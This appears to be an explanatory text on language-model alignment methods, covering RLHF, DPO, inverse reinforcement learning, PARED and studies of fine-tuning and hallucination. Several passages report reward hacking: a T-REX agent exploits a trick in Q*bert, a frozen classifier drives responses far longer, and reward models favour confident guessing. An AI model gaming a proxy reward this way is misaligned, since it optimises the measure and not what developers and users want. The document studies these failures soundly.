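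$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong length for the bridge 90% of the time and writes "I don't know" 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the admission two points higher. With β = 1, the probability of "I don't know" rises to 45%, and with β = 0.5 it rises to 86%. If the reference model never wrote "I don't know", the probability would stay at zero whatever the reward, which is why the phrase has to come from SFT or pretraining.

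Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln(π\*(*y* | *x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)) + β ln *Z*(*x*). Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) in practice, because it is a sum over all possible answers, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss gives

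$$\text{DPO loss} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training lowers this loss by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one than it was under the reference model. MIT CSAIL's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the announcement of a talk by one of DPO's inventors, describes DPO as simpler to implement than the older procedure, with lower computing costs and fewer potential instabilities.

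DPO can also train on a fixed set of comparisons between answers that another model wrote. This is convenient but gives up the original advantage, because the learner might not have produced either answer.

### Surpassing the teacher

Zeng and colleagues attribute part of RLHF's advantage over SFT to exploration, which lets the model find better answers than any in the demonstrations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) had already reported a similar result in simulated robotics and Atari games. Earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inferred a reward that made the demonstrator appear nearly optimal, so the learner rarely did much better than the demonstrator. The paper's method, T-REX, instead infers a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

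T-REX starts with recordings ranked from worst to best. It cuts short clips from pairs of recordings and trains a network to assign a reward to each moment, so that the clip from the better recording has the higher total. The loss is again the Bradley–Terry loss, with these totals as the scores. Reinforcement learning then trains an agent to maximize the reward. T-REX needs a record of what happened but not of the demonstrator's actions, so the agent can find its own.

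The agent beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. These demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing programs, and Brown and colleagues ranked them by true score. With recordings of novice human players, also ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games. When crowd workers ranked the programs' recordings instead, they ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

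To surpass its teacher in this way, a learner needs demonstrations of varying quality and a roughly correct ranking. It also needs a way to practise, although *TROFI* (2025) applies the learned reward to recorded behaviour instead. The most doubtful assumption is that the differences between poor and mediocre play also separate mediocre play from excellent play. This assumption failed in the game Hero, where T-REX scored nothing and the best demonstration had scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won. T-REX had its most striking success in Q\*bert, where it scored 32,346 points against a best demonstration of 800, but it did so by repeating a trick that lured an enemy off the edge, and the learned reward did not track the true score well.

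Text carries the same risk. If the better answers in a set of comparisons also tend to be longer, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

### Using a few demonstrations as comparisons

Developers can also obtain comparisons without asking anyone to judge, by assuming that a person's own writing is better than the model's. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, used this assumption in DITTO, a method for adapting a model to one person's style with fewer than ten demonstrations:

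1. A short round of SFT on the demonstrations produces the starting model, which also serves as the reference model throughout.
2. The model writes several answers to each demonstrated prompt.
3. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers. In 70% of them, the demonstration beats an answer from the current model, and in 20% it beats an answer from an earlier version. In the remaining 10%, a later version's answer beats an earlier version's.
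4. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on real emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, using seven texts by each as demonstrations. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and had GPT-4 judge which of two outputs sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods on average, while SFT won 65%.

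In a study of DITTO, 16 people each supplied four emails and then compared outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT won 55.5%, and GPT-4 won 51.6% when given the person's emails as examples. Participants could start their emails from GPT-4 drafts and typically changed nearly half of the text, so these demonstrations were not purely human writing.

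DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the model wrote all its answers at the start instead of writing new ones as it improved, which supports the case for judging the model's current answers. However, Shaikh and colleagues also found that demonstrations used in DITTO conveyed an individual's preferences with about a tenth as much data as pairwise judgements. If a developer wants to match one person's style, asking that person to write demonstrations may be a better use of the person's time.

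Like T-REX, DITTO can in theory surpass the demonstrator. Write π̂ for the trained model, π\* for the model that would best balance the true reward against the KL penalty, and *J*(π\*) for its reward minus the penalty. Shaikh and colleagues prove that π̂ earns more reward than the demonstrations if

$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[r] > \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

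For the model to surpass the demonstrator, the demonstrations must leave enough room for improvement, and training must bring the model close enough to π\*. But DITTO's comparisons assume that the demonstrator already earns the highest possible reward, which leaves no room for improvement.

That assumption is reasonable for style, because a person is the best authority on how they write, but much less so for facts. If the phone company used DITTO, the method would always rank "€5" from a transcript above "Which plan are you on?" from the model. It would also rank a date that a human writer had looked up above the model's "I don't know". Both rankings would train the model against the behaviour that comparisons are meant to encourage.

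### What the judge may get wrong

A human judge can prefer "I don't know" to a false statement only if they recognize that the statement is false. Suppose the model should lose 3 points for an error, but the judge spots only half of the errors and scores the rest as correct. The average penalty for an error is then 1 point, and the confidence the model needs to justify answering falls from 75% to 50%. If the judge spots only a quarter of the errors, the average penalty is zero, and the model does best by always guessing. The Decoder reports that Schulman recognized this problem, since labelers may lack the information to check a claim. Errors are also harder to spot in long answers, where the only mistake may be in one of a hundred lines of code.

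Judges may also dislike the behaviour that developers want to teach. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this bias. *The Polite Liar* (2025) claims that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty. Both papers rely on earlier research for these claims. Schulman similarly worried that human approval rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right".

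Comparisons also show which answer is better, but not by how much. Every judge might rank a correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above an error, but that ranking fits any positive value of *c*. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of each gap from how often judges disagree. Suppose they prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, and "I don't know" to an error 75% of the time. The gaps are then ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and ln 3 ≈ 1.1, so the penalty for an error is half the reward for a correct answer. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the model should guess whenever it has more than a 33% chance of being right. Raising that threshold to 75% would require judges to prefer "I don't know" to an error in 729 of 730 comparisons. The threshold therefore depends on how consistent the judges are, even when some errors are harmless and others could kill someone.

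The reward model adds errors of its own. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that reward models with identical configurations gave inconsistent scores to the same answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that such a model outputs a single score without indicating how certain that score is. In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) argued more broadly that RLHF replaces the true objective with a series of approximations, each of which can take the result further from what developers wanted.

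Evidence on whether RLHF reduces hallucination is mixed. One of Goldberg's readers cited InstructGPT results in which models hallucinated more after RLHF than after SFT alone. Another replied that this was true only of the largest version, with 175 billion parameters. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF and DPO reduced hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The effect depends heavily on how reliable people's comparisons are, which researchers have tested separately.

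A well-informed judge can even recreate the original mismatch. Suppose the phone company's judge can see the customer's plan and ranks the right fee first, a question second and the wrong fee last. The judge will then prefer "€5" to "Which plan are you on?" for the 80% of customers on the basic plan, and the question for the other 20%. A reward model given only the conversation learns to score "€5" above the question, no matter how much harm a wrong fee does. A judge who couldn't see the plan would probably prefer the question, but hiding information from judges is a poor general rule because they need it to catch false statements.

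## The case for inferring the goal behind the demonstrations

Developers can also obtain a reward without asking anyone to compare answers. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they look for a reward under which the demonstrations score well, then train the model to score well under it too, without requiring it to copy the demonstrations.

Christiano's block-stacking robot knocks the pile over when it copies the person's speed. If the developer could infer that the person wanted a finished stack, the robot could take ten seconds and succeed. The phone company could likewise train a model to ask about the plan, although no agent ever asked, if it could infer that its agents want customers to hear the right fee. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say that a reward is usually a shorter and more robust description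 of a task than a full set of actions, but they also prove that behaviour alone is not enough to infer the goal.

### Finding a reward that explains the demonstrations

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. If every response earns zero, for example, then every response is optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL narrows the choice by assuming that demonstrators choose better responses more often, though not always:

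$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as probable. The developer then searches for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, adapt this to language models by reusing the RLHF formula for the best model π<sub>r</sub>, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescales them. RLHF starts from a known reward, whereas Li and colleagues look for the reward whose best model would most probably have produced the demonstrations. If φ stands for the reward model's weights, the gradient is

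$$\nabla_\phi \ln \pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\nabla_\phi r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \pi_r}\nabla_\phi r(x,\tilde y)\Big]$$

Training therefore raises the reward for the demonstrated response *y* and lowers it for the model's own responses *ỹ*. The model's responses serve as the losing answers in comparisons with the demonstrations, so no judge is needed.

Li and colleagues give an example in which a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them equal probability, and the demonstrator always chooses the third. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moves all the probability to the third response. With β = 1 and rewards limited to between 0 and 1, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) gives the third response *e*/(*e* + 2), or about 58%, and leaves about 21% for each of the others. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage because the pretrained model's other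 responses may be worth keeping.

However, the difference comes entirely from the limit on the reward. Without that limit, the reward for the third response would keep growing, and IRL would reach the same result as SFT. More generally, a reward of β ln(π<sub>demo</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) makes π<sub>r</sub> identical to the demonstrator, so IRL with an unrestricted reward has the same ideal solution as SFT. To get a different result, developers must restrict what the reward can depend on or rely on IRL training to approach that solution differently than SFT does.

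### Using a classifier as the reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces the search for a reward with a contest. A classifier, also called a discriminator, receives a mixture of demonstrations and model samples and estimates the probability *D* that each one is a demonstration. With enough data and no restriction on the classifier, the best estimate is

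$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y)}{p_{\text{demo}}(y) + p_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

The model then trains on a reward that rises with *D*, such as ln *D*. Suppose demonstrators end 30% of their answers with a safety warning, the model ends 10% of its answers with one, and the classifier uses only this feature. An answer with a warning has *D* = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and gets a reward of ln 0.75 ≈ −0.29. An answer without one has *D* = 0.7/1.6 ≈ 0.44 and gets about −0.83, so the model learns to add warnings. The developer must refit the classifier as the model changes. Once the model also adds warnings to 30% of its answers, the refitted classifier gives *D* = 0.5 for both kinds of answer, and they get the same reward.

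### How SFT fits in

SFT also matches the demonstrator's distribution, but with a different measure of distance. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the model's distributions over whole responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{demo}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{demo}}}\big[\ln \pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{demo}}}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

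Training cannot change the first term, and the second, including its minus sign, is the average SFT loss, so SFT minimizes this "forward" divergence. The reverse divergence, KL(π<sub>θ</sub> ‖ π<sub>demo</sub>), averages over the model's responses. Computing it directly requires the demonstrator's probability for each response, which is unknown. However, a classifier can estimate the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the model's, because ln(*D*/(1 − *D*)) approximates ln(π<sub>demo</sub>/π<sub>θ</sub>). The original GAIL minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which differs from both.

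The choice of divergence matters when the model cannot match the demonstrator exactly. Suppose a demonstrator solves half of a set of quadratic equations by factoring and half by completing the square, and training must select one of two models. Model A factors 99% of the time and completes the square 1% of the time. Model B uses each method a quarter of the time and writes an incoherent mix of the two in the remaining half. The forward divergence is 1.61 for A and 0.69 for B, so SFT would select B. The reverse divergence is 0.64 for A and infinite for B, because B writes solutions the demonstrator never would, so minimizing it would select A. Researchers call minimizing forward divergence mass-covering and minimizing reverse divergence mode-seeking.

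Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* that both divergences have the same minimum if the data cover everything and the model can represent any distribution. The phone company's model can represent an 80–20 split between two fees, so changing the divergence would still leave it wrong 32% of the time.

### Versions for language models

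Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned an IRL method called IQLearn into SFT with an added penalty. For each demonstrated token, the loss is

$$-\ln \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(v(s) + \ln \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big)^2$$

Here *s* is the text so far, *a* is the next token, *s*′ is the text with that token added, and *v* is a learned estimate of how promising a partial text is. The constant γ discounts future value. The penalty favours models in which a token's log-probability matches the change in value it brings, so training on one token partly reflects what follows. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary SFT. The method needs no new samples from the model, so it adds little computation. An update took 196 milliseconds on the smallest model, compared with 189 for SFT.

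The training data were mostly human-written, which is rare in this literature. They included summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, solutions to GSM8K problems, and translations into German. In models of up to three billion parameters, Wulfmeier and colleagues found small gains in task performance and clearer gains in the variety of outputs. Performance gains were larger for small datasets and long answers, as the theory of compounding errors would predict.

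Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether the inferred reward measured quality. In a variant that included some of the model's own samples, the reward's rank correlation was 0.64 with a standard summary score, 0.43 with a standard translation score, and only 0.17 with correct answers on GSM8K. They suggest that the reward is harder to learn on GSM8K because only the final number counts. The reward may also be hard to learn for questions about a fee or a date, where one or two tokens decide whether the answer is right.

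Other methods use the language model itself as the reward. SPIN, from early 2024, applies direct preference optimization (DPO) to pairs in which the demonstration is always preferred to the model's own response. Li and colleagues derived a closely related method, IRFT, from their IRL formula and showed that SPIN is a special case. IRFT used 50,000 dialogues from the ChatGPT-written UltraChat collection to train a seven-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, raising its average score on six benchmarks from 59.48% to 61.03%. SPIN reached 61.02% in its second round, so the main contribution of the new derivation was to explain SPIN.

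Li and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on 10,000 preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues in which a language model wrote the assistant's side. The resulting model beat SFT, but the outside reward model that scored the results had also selected the 10,000 answers. A more informative test compared the probabilities the models gave to preferred and rejected answers not seen in training. The IRL models gave higher probability to the preferred answers, while the SFT model gave higher probability to the rejected ones.

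Xiao and colleagues found a weakness in SPIN. Its loss depends only on the gap between the demonstration and the model's own response. If training lowers the log-probability of the first by 2 and of the second by 5, the loss improves, yet the demonstration is now about seven times less probable. Their method, generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL), classifies the two responses separately. In its logistic version, with π<sub>t</sub> for the earlier model that wrote the response *ỹ*, the loss is

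$$-\ln \sigma\big(f(x,y)\big) - \ln\big(1-\sigma(f(x,\tilde y))\big), \qquad f(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + \gamma$$

The constant γ gives extra weight to the demonstrations. The first term falls only if the demonstration itself becomes more probable. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with this objective on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a model-written dataset, solved 31.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 28.6% for SPIN and 28.1% for SFT. On a coding test, the scores were 36.6%, 31.7% and 26.8%, respectively.

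### Self-Rewarding PPO

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, do not train a reward at all. They run SFT first, then score each response by how much SFT changed its probability:

$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}(y \mid x)}$$

A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then trains the SFT model on this reward. This step needs no further demonstrations, so developers can add prompts for which nobody has written an answer.

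The reward pushes the model further in the direction that SFT took. Suppose that on unfamiliar questions the pretrained model admits ignorance 20% of the time, and SFT on confident demonstrations reduces this to 5%. An admission gets a reward of ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ −1.39, while an answer gets ln(0.95/0.80) ≈ 0.17. With the SFT model as the reference and a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the best model under this reward admits ignorance only 0.2% of the time. A short training run wouldn't go that far, but the reward reinforces whichever habit SFT has taught, whether that is guessing or honestly admitting ignorance.

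Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Mistral-7B on Tulu-v2-mix, a collection of 326,000 human- and model-written examples, then ran PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 29.96 after SFT to 32.43 after PPO. SPIN reached 28.29, and extending SFT from two to six passes over the data lowered the score to 24.22. In another experiment, they added 9,000 GPT-4 answers to the SFT data for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. PPO then raised its instruction-following score from 31.5% to 45.4% and its GSM8K score from 47.3% to 53.2%, but its scores on graduate-level science questions fell slightly.

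Some of the improvement in conversation probably came from longer answers. Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but only from 9.0% to 12.5% after a correction for length. An earlier version of the method rewarded every token separately. Nearly all of these rewards were non-negative, so the model wrote longer and longer answers. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by computing one reward for the whole response and assigning it to the final token.

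### PARED

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) restricted the reward to a few properties that a developer can inspect. The paper acknowledges that language models, not humans, wrote all the demonstrations. GPT-5.1 answered prompts from Anthropic-HH twice, once for an adult and once for a child, and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered prompts from UltraFeedback.

Their method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, scores its helpfulness and harmlessness. Five more numbers describe its mix of topics, and the last is its length. A logistic classifier then separates demonstrations from the model's responses:

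$$D(z) = \sigma\big(w^\top P_2(z) + b\big), \qquad r = \ln D(z)$$

Here *z* is the list of eight numbers, and *P*<sub>2</sub>(*z*) contains those numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. The weights *w* set how much each term contributes. Adults and children have separate classifiers but share one language model. During training, the model writes four responses to each prompt, and reinforcement learning favours those with higher rewards, subject to a KL penalty. Each classifier is refitted throughout training, with half the weight on recent responses and their matching demonstrations.

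A classifier can also select answers without training the language model. Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 answers to each prompt and compared the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random. The selected answer won 58.2% of the decided comparisons, which is modest given that a demonstration outscored a GPT-OSS-20B answer about 87% of the time. In a control experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without. The answers written with the instructions outscored the others only about 68% of the time, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognize GPT-5.1 rather than good answers.

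The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B, both already tuned to follow instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained model won, excluding ties. "Direct reward" means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no classifier.

| Training | Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, 500 demonstrations | Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, 4,000 on UltraFeedback |
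|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| DPO | 46.9% | – | 47.1% | – |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | – | 68.4% | – |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – | 54.2% | – |
| SFT, then direct reward | 73.8% | – | 75.9% | – |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 66.6% |

In the first column, PARED alone does worse than SFT, but PARED after SFT does best. Adding PARED after SFT raised the result from 71.9% to 80.1% for adults and from 85.8% to 91.5% for children. With 500 demonstrations, PARED beats SFT from either starting point, probably because 500 examples are enough to estimate a few dozen weights but too few to teach a language model a style. PARED also used much more computation, training for 1,250 steps on newly written responses, while SFT made a single pass over the demonstrations.

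The lead over DPO is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals, 83.0–88.2% for PARED and 78.9–84.7% for DPO, overlap and do not account for variation between training runs. The two models were also never compared directly with each other.

The direct-reward results are a bigger problem for the idea that PARED recovers a goal from demonstrations. For the original Qwen model, PARED does no better than maximizing Gemma's two scores. For the smaller Gemma model, it does much worse, at 61.8% against 75.9% after SFT. Two of PARED's eight features are judgements of quality, so the demonstrations only have to determine how much each feature should count. Learning these weights from demonstrations helped Qwen after SFT but not Gemma.

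Matching the demonstrations more closely does not explain the best result either. Wiliński and colleagues measured how far the model's responses were from the demonstrations on eight features. This distance fell from 0.065 to 0.020 when training began from the original Qwen model, but rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 when training began after SFT, yet the judge preferred the answers from the model trained after SFT.

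### A reward that favoured length

The inspectable weights helped explain a failure in one experiment. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and froze it while training the Qwen model that had already been through SFT. The classifier had learned that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations, with weights on length of +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children. During training, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532.

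The frozen classifier rated the model's long responses as more expert than the expert's own, and by the end of training a demonstration outscored one of the model's responses less than 8% of the time. When the classifier was regularly refitted, responses averaged 648 tokens at the end, and the classifier was close to chance at telling them from demonstrations. The model trained with refitting had a win rate of 85.8% against the original model, compared with 58.1% for the one trained with the frozen classifier.

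Removing length from the features worked about as well. The model trained after SFT reached 84.6% with refitting and 83.7% without it. Starting from the original Qwen model, PARED with refitting also reached 84.6%, compared with 72.1% when length was included and 79.0% for SFT. Wiliński and colleagues separately evaluated the models trained without length, so small differences mean little. But a gain of more than 12 points from removing one feature suggests that the developer's choice of features matters as much as the choice between imitation and IRL.

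A similar problem arose in *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which, according to Wiliński and colleagues, combines a classifier with an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. Classifiers that read whole stories used length as a shortcut and made training unstable. Training was more stable when the classifiers read summaries instead.

### Why behaviour does not determine the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour π as the output of a planner *p* applied to a reward *R*:

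$$\pi = p(R)$$

The planner represents everything that turns wishes into actions, including forgetfulness, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The proof is short because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour meets this condition.

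A writer might state that a bridge opened in 1931 when it opened in 1932. Four different explanations predict this sentence. The writer may want to tell the truth and be mistaken. They may care about nothing and write dates out of habit, or they may want to write "1931" for its own sake. Or they may want to avoid writing "1931" but always act against their own goals.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. A program that already describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to add that the person wants to do exactly this. A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases, and when and how strongly each one operates, so it is probably much longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing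 to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. This part of the argument depends on the choice of programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are long is informal.

More demonstrations would not solve the problem, because the proof assumes that the observer knows the person's behaviour in every situation. To make progress, a developer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they fail, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A pretrained language model may have absorbed some of them from text, though the methods described above do not rely on this.

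IRL methods make such assumptions. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that demonstrators make random mistakes but no systematic ones. This excludes the strangest explanations, but it also means that the method treats persistent errors as goals. If writers repeat a popular misconception nine times out of ten, the method assigns the misconception a reward ln 9 ≈ 2.2 points higher than the truth. The method also can't determine whether speed was part of the goal if every demonstrator stacks blocks in three seconds.

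The phone company's transcripts are just as ambiguous. Agents who never ask about a plan may already know it, or they may dislike asking questions. A screen recording would help separate these explanations, so here a better record could replace part of the missing assumption.

### Whether an inferred reward would discourage guessing

IRL could penalize the phone company's model for asking about the plan even more than SFT does. If the model asks in 10% of conversations, its SFT loss rises by only −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. A classifier trained on the transcripts would learn that no agent ever asks, so *D* would approach zero for the question and the penalty, ln *D*, would grow without limit.

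This happens because the reward scores the text of a response rather than its effect. A robot can earn a reward for a finished stack, however it moved. In the language-model methods above, the reward depends on the prompt and the response, so the model has no separate outcome to reach in its own way. To reward the model when a customer hears the right fee, the company would need simulated customers with known plans, and it would still have to decide how heavily to penalize asking a question, as in the Bayesian remedy for the imitation gap.

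For factual questions, the result depends on what the classifier knows. Suppose demonstrators look up the lengths of obscure bridges and find the right one 95% of the time. In the other 5%, they say that they don't know. The model gives the right length 10% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, and says that it doesn't know in the remaining 30%. A classifier that cannot check lengths sees only whether an answer contains one:

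| Response | *D* if the classifier cannot check lengths | Reward | *D* if it can | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right length | 0.58 | −0.55 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Wrong length | 0.58 | −0.55 | 0 | no lower limit |
| "I don't know" | 0.14 | −1.95 | 0.14 | −1.95 |

The uninformed classifier rewards specific answers whether they are right or wrong, so it would preserve guessing. The informed classifier ranks an admission of ignorance above a wrong answer, even though demonstrators seldom admitted ignorance. But if they never did, *D* would be zero for both responses, and the reward would not favor honesty.

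PARED's features capture accuracy only as far as Gemma's helpfulness score reflects it. In SPIN and GSIL, the language model is its own classifier, so it may be unable to detect errors about facts it hasn't learned. Giving the classifier the demonstrator's answer to the same question alongside the model's could help it detect such errors. Wiliński and colleagues describe RARO, a 2025 method that trains on such pairs of answers to teach reasoning.

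None of the studies described here measures whether IRL makes a model guess less. The nearest evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Xiao and colleagues raised the score from 40.4% after SFT to between 55% and 59% with different versions of GSIL, and SPIN reached 54.0%. The gain is large, but the benchmark is usually scored by whether a model prefers true answers to false ones from a list, so a model could improve on it and still invent the length of a bridge. A direct test would train one model by SFT and another by IRL on the same human-written answers, include facts the original model did not know, and count errors and admissions of ignorance separately.

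## Do unfamiliar facts teach guessing or damage existing knowledge?

Suppose a model trains on many demonstrations that state facts it never learned in pretraining, such as the length of an obscure bridge, and afterwards makes more factual errors. One explanation, which Schulman proposed, is that the model has learned to answer whether or not it knows, so it invents lengths for other obscure bridges. Another is that storing the new facts has disturbed facts already in the weights, so the model gets the length of a famous bridge wrong even though it used to know it.

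The two explanations call for different remedies. If unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess, it should be trained to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Damage to existing knowledge calls for a training method that preserves that knowledge, which might then let the model learn the new facts safely.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Testing either explanation requires knowing which facts are new to a model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, determined this for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that is now obsolete. They used EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions and answers generated from Wikidata entries, so no human demonstrator wrote the responses. The pretrained model answered each question under ten different prompts, giving its most probable answer once per prompt and then 16 more answers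 sampled with some randomness.

| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | – | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | – | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

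The sorting seems reliable, since no model fine-tuned on a single category answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 examples with different shares of Unknown facts. It learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after five to ten passes over the data, the model had learned few of the Unknown examples and they did almost no harm. The harm came when training continued for 50 passes and the model memorized them. A simple linear formula described the results well:

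$$\text{test accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3 \times (\text{share of Known examples learned}) - 8.3 \times (\text{share of Unknown examples learned})$$

Accuracy is in percentage points, and both shares are fractions of the whole training set. In a set that is half Unknown, memorizing all the Unknown examples should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. It also fell, though by less, on question types absent from training. For example, a model trained on questions about where places are became worse at answering questions about who founded companies.

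Gekhman and colleagues interpret this spread as a sign that the model had learned to answer without a basis in its knowledge. But they counted an error as a hallucination if the model had known the answer before fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that such errors include facts the model had forgotten. In one result that looks a lot like forgetting, the model answered only 55.8% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly after 50 passes over a set of only Unknown facts, compared with 95.6% at the early stopping point.

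They also replaced the answers to the Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy did not fall with longer training. Of all the test questions, it got about 22% wrong and 36% right, compared with 57% and 43% for the model trained on the real answers. The drop in errors fits both explanations, because relabelling removes both the new facts and the encouragement to guess.

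### Guesses that follow the training targets

The evidence for a learned habit is strongest on questions that the model could not answer in the first place. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the observation that a model can lower its training loss on unfamiliar examples without learning any of them. It only has to find the single distribution of answers that fits them best as a group:

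$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} -\ln P(y_i)$$

This "blind guess" ignores the question. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. If half of those answers are B and half are C, the best blind guess is B or C with equal probability. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this guess for unfamiliar new questions.

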